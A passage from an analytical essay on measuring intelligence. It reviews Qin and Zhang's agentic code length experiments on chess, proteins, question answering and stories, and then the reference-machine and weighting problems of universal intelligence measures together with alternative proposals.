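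Code length is therefore closely related to the logarithm of the success rate, which Qin and Zhang consider an advantage. If a component raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, both rates look like zero on a chart, but the component saves 90 bits. Arithmetic coding can measure this saving because one can calculate the probability of a given target however small it is. Seed coding can't detect the improvement, because at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ nobody would find a successful seed and the sender would have to use the fallback.

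### Five experiments

Qin and Zhang tested the measure in five settings, with two experiments on proteins. They describe the experiments as small and exploratory. Code lengths are in bits.

| Target | Model | Sample | Baseline | With the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | SmolLM2-360M | 1 megabyte | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 |
| Chess moves | SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 100 games, 6,005 moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 |
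| Hidden parts of proteins | ESM2 | 100 proteins | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 |
| Any acceptable protein | Random changes to known proteins | 100 proteins | 402.99 per protein | 27.58 |
| Answers to questions | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 questions | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 |
| Short stories | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64 stories | 445.5 per story | 127.5 |

The reversed-text experiment measures the effect of a tool that reverses lines, using Wikipedia text with the characters in every line reversed. Without the tool, the model has to predict the backwards text directly, whereas with it the decoder reconstructs normal text and then reverses each line. This saved about 2.2 million bits over the whole file, although a program that reverses lines needs only a few dozen characters. The reversed text therefore has almost the same algorithmic complexity as the original, and the saving mainly shows how badly this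 model predicts reversed text.

The chess experiment isolates the effect of an environment's rules. The baseline encodes each game as ordinary text, so the model assigns some probability to illegal moves. The improved system lists the legal moves at each turn and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the model assigns 10% to the actual move and 40% to all the legal moves together, the rescaled probability is 25%, and the move takes 2 bits to encode instead of 3.3.

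The list saved 3.283 bits per move, but Qin and Zhang omit an important baseline, which is to number the legal moves and send the number of the one played. This takes about 5.11 bits per move in a sample of human games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, while the system with the language model takes 6.545. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the system would do better without its language model.

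The chess site Lichess does better still with a few simple rules. Its *Developer update* describes a compressor that puts captures and other likely moves near the top of the list and gives the shortest codes to the places in the list used most often. Cognetta puts its average at about 4.4 bits per move.

### Two tests on proteins

Both protein experiments use 50 proteins from each of two families. In the exact version, the decoder sees about 70% of a protein's amino acids and has to reconstruct the rest. The baseline uses only the predictions of ESM2, a language model trained on proteins. The component is a template, which is a similar protein from the same family. The system combines the template's amino acids with ESM2's predictions.

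With a fixed estimate of the template's reliability, the average code length fell from 200.65 to 143.83 bits. It fell to 116.80 bits when the system estimated the reliability from the visible amino acids, so the better estimate alone saved 27.03 bits. The full system beat the baseline on 71 proteins, lost on 24 and tied on 5. This is the most convincing experiment, because measuring the same improvement by success rate would require a huge number of attempts at reconstructing whole proteins.

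In the other version, the decoder may produce any protein that has a suitable length, contains the family's typical patterns, and is assigned to that family by a standard search program. The generator takes a known protein from the family and changes its amino acids at a rate of 30%. The baseline makes up to 32 attempts without feedback on why any of them failed. The improved system receives feedback on which patterns are missing and has up to two chances to repair them.

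The repairs raised the success rate from 68% to 98% and saved 375.41 bits per protein. The size of this saving depends mostly on how many bits a fallback takes. A success takes only a few bits, so the baseline's average implies that each fallback takes about 1,250. Preventing 30 fallbacks in 100 proteins therefore saves an average of 0.30 × 1,250 = 375 bits per protein, nearly all of the total. If a better fallback had taken half as many bits, the repairs would have saved about half as much, even though they fixed the same proteins.

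The standard is also too easy to meet. It is nearly the same for all 50 proteins in a family, so a decoder could probably pass almost every time by copying one known member unchanged. The repairs mostly undo damage that the generator caused.

### Retrieved documents and retold stories

The question-answering experiment isolates the effect of documents on code length. The sender encodes the answer to a HotpotQA question with arithmetic coding, and the decoder has to reproduce it exactly. Without documents, an answer took 24.46 bits on average. The two relevant passages reduced this to 6.17 bits, all ten passages to 7.34, and two irrelevant passages only to 21.52. A 24.46-bit answer has a probability of about one in 23 million, compared with about one in 72 for a 6.17-bit answer.

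The relevant passages helped on all 100 questions. The irrelevant ones helped on 76 and made the other 24 harder, in one case by 11.6 bits. A success rate would not show much of this variation.

The experiment tests documents rather than a retriever, because the dataset's labels determined which passages the model received. Identifying two passages out of ten takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Adding these bits to the message brings the total for the two relevant passages to 11.7 bits, which is worse than giving the model all ten. Even the set of ten is unrealistically good, since the dataset guarantees that it includes the right two.

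The story experiment uses seed coding. The sender writes a summary, encodes it exactly, and adds the number of a seed, chosen from eight, that lets the model expand the summary into an acceptable story. Another language model, from DeepSeek, judges whether the characters, conflict, main events and ending match the original. If no seed works, the sender encodes the original story instead, which takes 445.5 bits on average, compared with 2,820.2 for gzip.

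When the sender could try only one summary, 64.1% of the stories succeeded and the average was 292.1 bits. With eight summaries, every story succeeded and the average fell to 175.3 bits. With 64, it fell to 127.5 bits. Qin and Zhang conclude that a system's ability to compress depends on its computing budget, so a single number can't describe it.

Some of this improvement may come from errors by the judge, a limitation Qin and Zhang acknowledge. With 64 summaries and eight seeds, each target can have 512 candidate stories. If the judge accepts 1% of bad stories, it could make about five mistakes per target. The sender uses the shortest accepted summary, which may well be one accepted by mistake.

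Qin and Zhang also made the standard stricter in steps, first requiring only the right characters and then adding the conflict, the events and the ending. The code length never fell, which they call a verified prediction, but it could not have fallen, because they applied each standard to the same saved candidates and each step only added a requirement.

### Acceptable outputs and lossless compression

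A message that leads to a different but acceptable story is not a lossless compression of the original. If we treat the whole decoder as given, the 127.5 bits are an upper bound on the algorithmic complexity of the simplest acceptable story, but not on that of the original. To recover the original, a receiver also needs the corrections.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that lossy compression needs at least two measurements: the message's size and how much of its meaning survives. Qin and Zhang likewise say that one should always report the standard along with the code length.

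The *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* of the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, in which entrants compress Wikipedia text, defends exact reconstruction partly because it is hard to say in advance which details are noise. For instance, a writer who confuses y and z may be using a particular country's keyboard, and a compressor that finds the connection has learned something real. That is a good reason to preserve every character of an encyclopedia. But someone who asks an agent a question usually wants a correct answer and doesn't care about the exact wording, so a looser standard is more sensible for most agents.

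### Knowledge and computation in the decoder

Agentic code length excludes the length of the decompressor, which the contest counts. In the reversed-text experiment, the model takes up 720 million bytes at two bytes per parameter, while the message takes up about 97,000.

In an extreme case, someone could put all 100 test games into the chess decoder. The sender could then identify any of them with 7 bits, or about 0.12 bits per move, and a system with no other information about chess would get an excellent score. The average is supposed to be over a distribution of games, not one fixed list, so testing on new games would expose the trick. But a tester may not know which games were in a language model's training data.

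Computation in the decoder also adds no bits to the code length, provided it stays within the computing budget. Many tasks come with a public test of success, such as checks that a program must pass. If the receiver can run the checks, it can try the seeds until one succeeds and needs no message. Qin and Zhang call this zero-bit reconstruction. They require a computing limit because without one the score could be zero for every such task that the system can eventually solve.

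*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests how much the decoder can contribute. The small model Haiku had failed 110 school mathematics problems that the larger model Opus could solve. After asking Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, Haiku solved 23.3% of the problems. When it answered its own questions instead, it solved 19.1%, so most of the gain came from its extra work rather than the ten bits from Opus.

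Qin and Zhang reply that the dependence on the protocol is intentional, calling it "a feature, not a nuisance". People always use a system with a particular model, set of tools and budget, and the measure shows how hard a task remains under those conditions. A short message means that the target is easy for this decoder, not that it contains little information. This is a good reply when we compare two versions of one system that differ in a small tool, but a less satisfactory one when we compare a small system that works out an answer with a huge one that has memorised it.

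They do recognise the problem when they define agentic pseudo-entropy, the lowest average code length that any program could achieve with a given model, tools and budget. The definition requires a limit on the program's length, because otherwise a programmer could write the missing knowledge into the program. But this limit doesn't count knowledge in the model or the tools, which the definition takes as given.

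Equal savings in bits may also correspond to unequal gains in ability. Qin and Zhang cite earlier work in which language models' ability rose almost linearly with compression, but *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship for models that write code.

### Fixed targets and open-ended action

In each experiment, the target existed before the system did anything. The chess system is scored on how well it predicts moves that people made in 2013, not on whether it wins, so an excellent player could score badly if it preferred different moves. When Cognetta used the Lichess compressor to rank the moves in a game between the grandmasters Gukesh and Ding, Gukesh had chosen its top move 6 times out of 42 and Ding twice. On average, both players' moves ranked about 11th.

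The experiments also involve little decision-making. A fixed program lists the legal moves at every turn, supplies the documents and starts the repairs, so no language model has to decide which tool it needs or when to stop. *PolyWorkBench* requires agents to complete long workflows, but it scores them by success rate rather than in bits.

Seed coding could in principle apply to open-ended tasks if the standard accepted any result that achieved the goal. But the sender would need to replay the agent's surroundings exactly, and Qin and Zhang restrict seed coding to environments where this is possible. They suggest that in theory one could treat all outside events as the output of one very long seed. In practice, nobody can rerun a negotiation between an agent and a customer with 1,024 different seeds to find out what the customer would have replied each time.

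## Why one agent gets different values in different environments

Agentic code length changes whenever a tester changes the tools, the documents or the computing budget. The other measures also depend on circumstances. A changed value can have any of five causes, some in the agent and its surroundings and others in the tester's choices.

A hypothetical robot predicts whether the light in its room will be on or off at the next step. It senses brightness but not colour, and it remembers its last ten readings. It will do better in a room where the light alternates than in one where the light follows coin tosses, because coin tosses contain no pattern that any agent could learn. In a third room, the light turns red just before it goes off, which is a perfect warning that the robot can't detect. In a fourth, the light flashes once every 20 steps. The robot senses every flash, but its memory is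 too short to time them, since ten dark readings look the same whether the next flash is one step away or ten.

The score can also change while the robot and the rooms stay the same. If the tester combines the scores from several rooms, the total depends on the weight of each room, and in universal intelligence those weights depend on the reference machine. If the tester estimates complexity with a compressor, the compressor's error may differ from room to room. For example, gzip greatly shortens a long record that repeats a random 30-kilobyte block, which fits inside its window, but hardly shortens one that repeats a 40-kilobyte block, although the true complexities are similar.

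A tester can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time. Adding a colour sensor will raise the robot's score in the room with the red warning, and giving it a memory of 20 readings will raise its score in the room with the flashes. If the score changes when the tester compresses the same records with another program, the compressor caused the change.

### Which causes affect which measure

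In the table, V is the reward that an agent can expect in a single environment.

| Measure | Regularities | Senses | Capacity | Machine or weights | Compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | V only | V only | V only | Yes | No |
| Zenil's programmability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the choice of inputs | Yes |
| Predictive intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the choice of environments | Yes |
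| Interactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a compressed estimate |
| Agentic code length | Yes | Yes, through tools and documents | Yes | Through the choice of targets | Counts as part of the system |

Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, so moving an agent from one to another changes V but not the total, Υ. Only a new reference machine changes Υ. In Lewandowski and colleagues' interactivity measure, the reference machine changes along with the environment, so a tester can't separate the machine's effect from that of the environment's regularities. In agentic code length, the language model does the compressing, so poor compression counts against the system. This is reasonable, but the tester still chooses the number of seeds and the fallback.

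An agent's capacity includes the knowledge it starts with. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. When each of two agents does better in some environments, their ranking by a combined score depends on how the environments are weighted.

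### A reversal of rank

Suppose two environments have complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights in Υ are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, while agent B earns 0.5 in the simpler one and 1 in the other. They earn the same in all other environments, so we can ignore those. Now suppose a different reference machine swaps the two complexities.

| Agent | Complexities 3 and 5 | Complexities 5 and 3 |
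|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 + 0 = 0.125 | 1/32 + 0 = 0.031 |
| B | 0.5/8 + 1/32 = 0.094 | 0.5/32 + 1/8 = 0.141 |

A leads on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes. A leads only when the environment where B excels is more than one bit more complex than the other environment.

The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this reversal. It limits the change in K to at most a constant c, but because the weights are 2^−K, each weight can still change by a factor of up to 2^c. A constant of two bits is enough for this reversal, and the constant between two reasonable machines may be hundreds of bits.

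### Machines that favour one environment

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that a tester can make almost the whole score depend on one environment. Choose any computable environment μ and any small positive number ε. There is a universal reference machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

The proof assumes that programs are self-delimiting and that the total reward in any environment lies between 0 and 1. Start with an ordinary machine and build a new one with these rules:

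1. The one-bit program 1 runs μ.
2. A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
3. A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the rest of its bits on the ordinary machine.

On the new machine, μ has a complexity of one bit, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs n + 1 extra bits. The weights on the ordinary machine add up to at most 1, so with n = 10 the other environments have a combined weight of at most 1/2,048.

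If μ is chess against a fixed weak opponent, Deep Blue gets nearly the highest possible score on this machine, though Legg and Hutter expected the program to score low. The new machine also passes the usual check for a suitable reference machine. It can run any ordinary program with 11 extra bits, and the ordinary machine can simulate it with a description of μ and a few instructions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, apply similar constructions to AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ if it uses the same machine as the test. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and observations, and a discount that keeps the total weight of future rewards finite. A set of weights is valid if it gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1. A valid set therefore stays valid if all its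 weights are shrunk and the freed weight is added to a single environment.

Whatever first action AIXI takes, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

A subtler construction makes any computable agent look nearly optimal, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent does anything else. They give this environment a weight of about 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. While the agent does nothing, both produce the same observations, so their relative weights never change. Acting has an expected reward below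 ε, because it can earn reward only in the unlikely case that the agent is in the ordinary mixture. Doing nothing is therefore the best choice if it earns more than ε. Leike and Hutter call such a set of weights a dogmatic prior, because the expected loss of reward keeps AIXI following an arbitrary rule.

In one example, the rule correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior would be right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Without such a threat, a bad choice of machine does limited damage to prediction. Changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant when a predictor based on a universal mixture of programs forecasts a computable sequence of bits. The predictor sees the correct bit at every step whatever it guessed, but an agent that never tries an action never finds out what that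 action would have done.

Allowing only natural machines would require a satisfactory definition of "natural", which nobody has. If we instead required a short translator to and from some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard, and the requirement would not exclude the dogmatic machines. When ε is about one thousandth, running ordinary programs on a dogmatic machine takes ten extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is short if the rule is as simple as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural machines by having universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the translators. The natural machines would be those that came up most often in the long run, but the method fails because no stable long-run distribution exists.

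*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the weights in the definition of Υ, making the score's dependence on them explicit. It also suggests choosing them symmetrically, so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. This fixes one point on the scale but does not determine the order of other agents, because an environment and its twin with reversed rewards can still have any combined weight.

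Restricting the weights can't produce a ranking that everyone must accept, because in the full class every agent has environments that suit it. If two deterministic agents act differently after some history, one computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's action and 0 forever for the second's. A second environment swaps these rewards. Leike and Hutter use environments of this kind to prove that, for any agent, however foolish, no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

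### Equal weights

Hibbard shows that weighting a finite set of environments equally can make the test useless. His environments are machines with a fixed number of states. In each state, a table specifies the observation, the reward and the next state for every possible action. He assumes that all machines with the same number of states have equal weight, that the test ends after a set number of steps, and that no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

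For example, suppose an environment has two states, which the agent visits in order, and in each state it presses left or right for a reward of 0 or 1. With four rewards to set, there are 16 possible reward tables. An agent that always presses left earns 1 in half of the tables at each step, so it averages 0.5 per step. An agent that switches buttons after a reward of 0 does no better on average, because among the tables that give it 0 in the first state, half give 1 for the other button in the second.

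The full proof pairs up environments in the same way. For any state and action, each environment is matched with one that differs only in the reward for that action in that state. The agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, and it never reaches the same state twice. So at every step, each reward is equally common across the whole set of environments, whatever the agent does.

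Hibbard points out that the physical universe probably satisfies the condition of never returning to an earlier state, because some irreversible process is always under way. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. In Hibbard's equally weighted set of environments, however, similar states are no more likely to have similar rewards than dissimilar ones. A useful test therefore has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future, so someone has to decide which kinds of regularity to include.

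### One deterministic environment is not enough

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single deterministic environment can serve as the whole test, however clever its design. He assumes that agents are also deterministic and that total rewards converge. For any agent A and any such environment, there is an agent B that earns the same reward while ignoring everything it observes, because B can repeat a recorded list of A's actions. Similarly, replaying someone's button presses in a video game reaches the same score as long as the game runs in exactly the same way.

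When the machine comes from Hibbard's construction and favours a deterministic environment, A and its blind copy have Υ scores within ε of each other, so Υ is a poor way to tell them apart.

The lemma doesn't cover environments that involve chance. If the game shuffles its levels before each run, the recording soon fails. Υ is the expected reward in one random environment, which first draws an environment according to the weights and then runs it. A single random environment can therefore replace many deterministic ones, provided its randomness requires different actions on different runs.

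Alexander tries to compare the intelligence of two agents without numerical weights by having each environment vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any rule meeting two mild conditions must always follow the same voter, which is undesirable by Alexander's lemma. With infinitely many voters there are other rules, but they depend on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that provably exists but that nobody can construct explicitly. Different ultrafilters can also produce different winners, so the method replaces the choice of weights with a choice of ultrafilter.

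### Is relativity a defect?

Legg and Hutter want a measure that covers humans, dogs, flies and robots, as well as systems without bodies, such as chatbots. Gamez (2025) has a similar aim for his revised measure. Hernandez-Orallo (2010), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, looked for a class of environments that would be fair to both biological and artificial systems. These projects make most sense if intelligence is a fairly stable trait, and research on people partly supports that idea. People who do well on tests of reasoning also tend to do well on tests of memory and processing speed, which psychologists attribute to a general factor called g. If animals and machines had something similar, the choice of environments would matter much less, because the same agents would score highest in almost all of them.

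Others hold that intelligence is relative by nature. Gamez argued in 2021 that every intelligence we know can comprehend only a narrow range of environments. He writes that people with an IQ of 180 can write scientific papers but can't identify patterns in large data sets. In a related result, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with finitely many internal states always has some patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) states that "intelligence is always intelligence with respect to some domain of inputs and outputs". Qin and Zhang likewise count relativity as an advantage of agentic code length.

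These arguments justify some of the five causes much better than others. When a robot does badly in a room because it can't sense the signals, or because the pattern is too long for its memory, we learn something about the robot. But if B overtakes A because the tester rewrote the environments in another programming language, we learn nothing new about either agent. The same is true if the ranking changes because a repeated block is longer than gzip's window. A defence of relativity should therefore cover regularities, senses and capacity, and treat differences caused by the choice of reference machine or compressor as errors to reduce.

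Intelligence is also more plausible as a stable trait over a limited set of environments than over all computable ones. If two deterministic agents ever act differently after the same history, each will outperform the other in some computable environment. Within a limited set, one agent may do better in every environment, and it then ranks higher whatever positive weights the environments are given. Testers don't need to agree on a reference machine to investigate how often this happens among the tasks that people, animals and machines actually face.

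### Averaging over a stated set

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter's definition still provides a measure when the set of environments is smaller. Hibbard proposes a concrete version in which the tester writes environments in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length, and uses numbers for actions and observations. Short programs that do arithmetic usually respond to similar actions in similar ways, as the physical world does, so agents can apply what they learn from one action to similar ones. The lower limit keeps a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit keeps the set finite, which makes it possible to give complex environments more weight than simple ones. Hibbard thinks they arguably should have more weight, since longer programs make harder test questions. Legg and Veness took a similarly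 practical approach when they sampled BF programs.

With equal weights, A and B from the earlier example average 0.5 and 0.75, so B leads. But if the tester adds three near-copies of the environment where A excels, A averages 0.8 and B 0.6. Choosing which environments to include therefore has the same effect as choosing weights. Gamez's correction for similar environments would help, but it needs a compressor. The main advantage of a stated set is that anyone can inspect it, object to it, and recalculate the average with other weights.

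### Reporting a profile

A tester can also publish each agent's separate results as a profile, (1, 0) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Changing the machine doesn't affect these figures, and anyone who knows which environment matters to them can choose between the agents. A profile is also harder for a blind copy to match, because one fixed list of actions can't match A in two environments that require different actions. Instead of covering different environments, a profile can list results for different amounts of a resource, such as the number of summaries the sender may try in Qin and Zhang's story experiment.

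However, a profile ranks two agents only when one is at least as good in every entry, and someone still has to choose the entries. Gamez considers what to include in a comparison of people and pigeons. Both can do some spatial reasoning, but pigeons are better at mapping and navigating their surroundings. If the tester adds navigation for the pigeons, other species will need their own tests too, and the result is an ad hoc collection in which each species does well on the part designed for it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* recommends basing the tests on computation, which would give the collection a common principle but leave the choice of environments open.

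### Fixing a domain

Choi avoids combining environments by measuring a system within one domain, such as arithmetic or chess. Intelligence density is

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of its complete description, including its data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other, so that K(o | o′) is close to K(o).

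A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. At the same 7 bits per entry, a table for all pairs of numbers up to 100 takes 70,000 bits and has a density of about 0.0002. The method taught in school needs the small table and roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying, 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length. Two n-digit numbers have about 10²ⁿ possible inputs, so the method's density is 6.6n/800, which is 0.83 for 100-digit numbers and 8.3 for 1,000-digit numbers.

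Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain gets larger. The school method of multiplication meets this definition, whereas a multiplication table only memorises the answers. An electronic circuit that adds n-bit numbers falls in between, because doubling n requires about twice as many components, which keeps the density constant.

This removes the weights between environments, and the test for unlimited growth also removes much of the tester's influence. For example, storing each of a neural network's parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 halves its density but doesn't affect whether the density keeps growing. The level of description still matters, since a brain described by its synapses and the same brain described by its molecules count as different systems with different outputs.

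An addition program, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all get the same result on the growth test, so it can't be used to rank them. Density at a fixed size can, but the ranking is strange. Choi estimates the brain's size at about 10¹⁴ bits, so on 100-digit multiplication the 800-bit program scores more than 100 billion times as high as a person who uses the same method. Choi accepts this as a consequence of covering many domains.

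The definition also doesn't require the outputs to be correct, which Choi treats as a separate question. The copying agent from the discussion of interactivity therefore scores very well. It has a tiny description and produces a different output for every input, so its density grows without limit and, at any given size, exceeds that of the multiplication program. One can reply that the agent does know the domain of copying, but then much depends on which domains are worth knowing.

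*On the universal definition of intelligence* raises a related concern about measures that suit systems built for a single problem. An intelligent agent should achieve many goals in various environments, so a measure must consider the variety of goals as well as the degree of success. Choi suggests adding the logarithms of the output counts for different domains, but that total depends on which domains the tester includes and omits the ability to master a new one. Choi treats Legg and Hutter's measure as a complement that covers this ability, but anyone who uses that measure still has to choose its weights.
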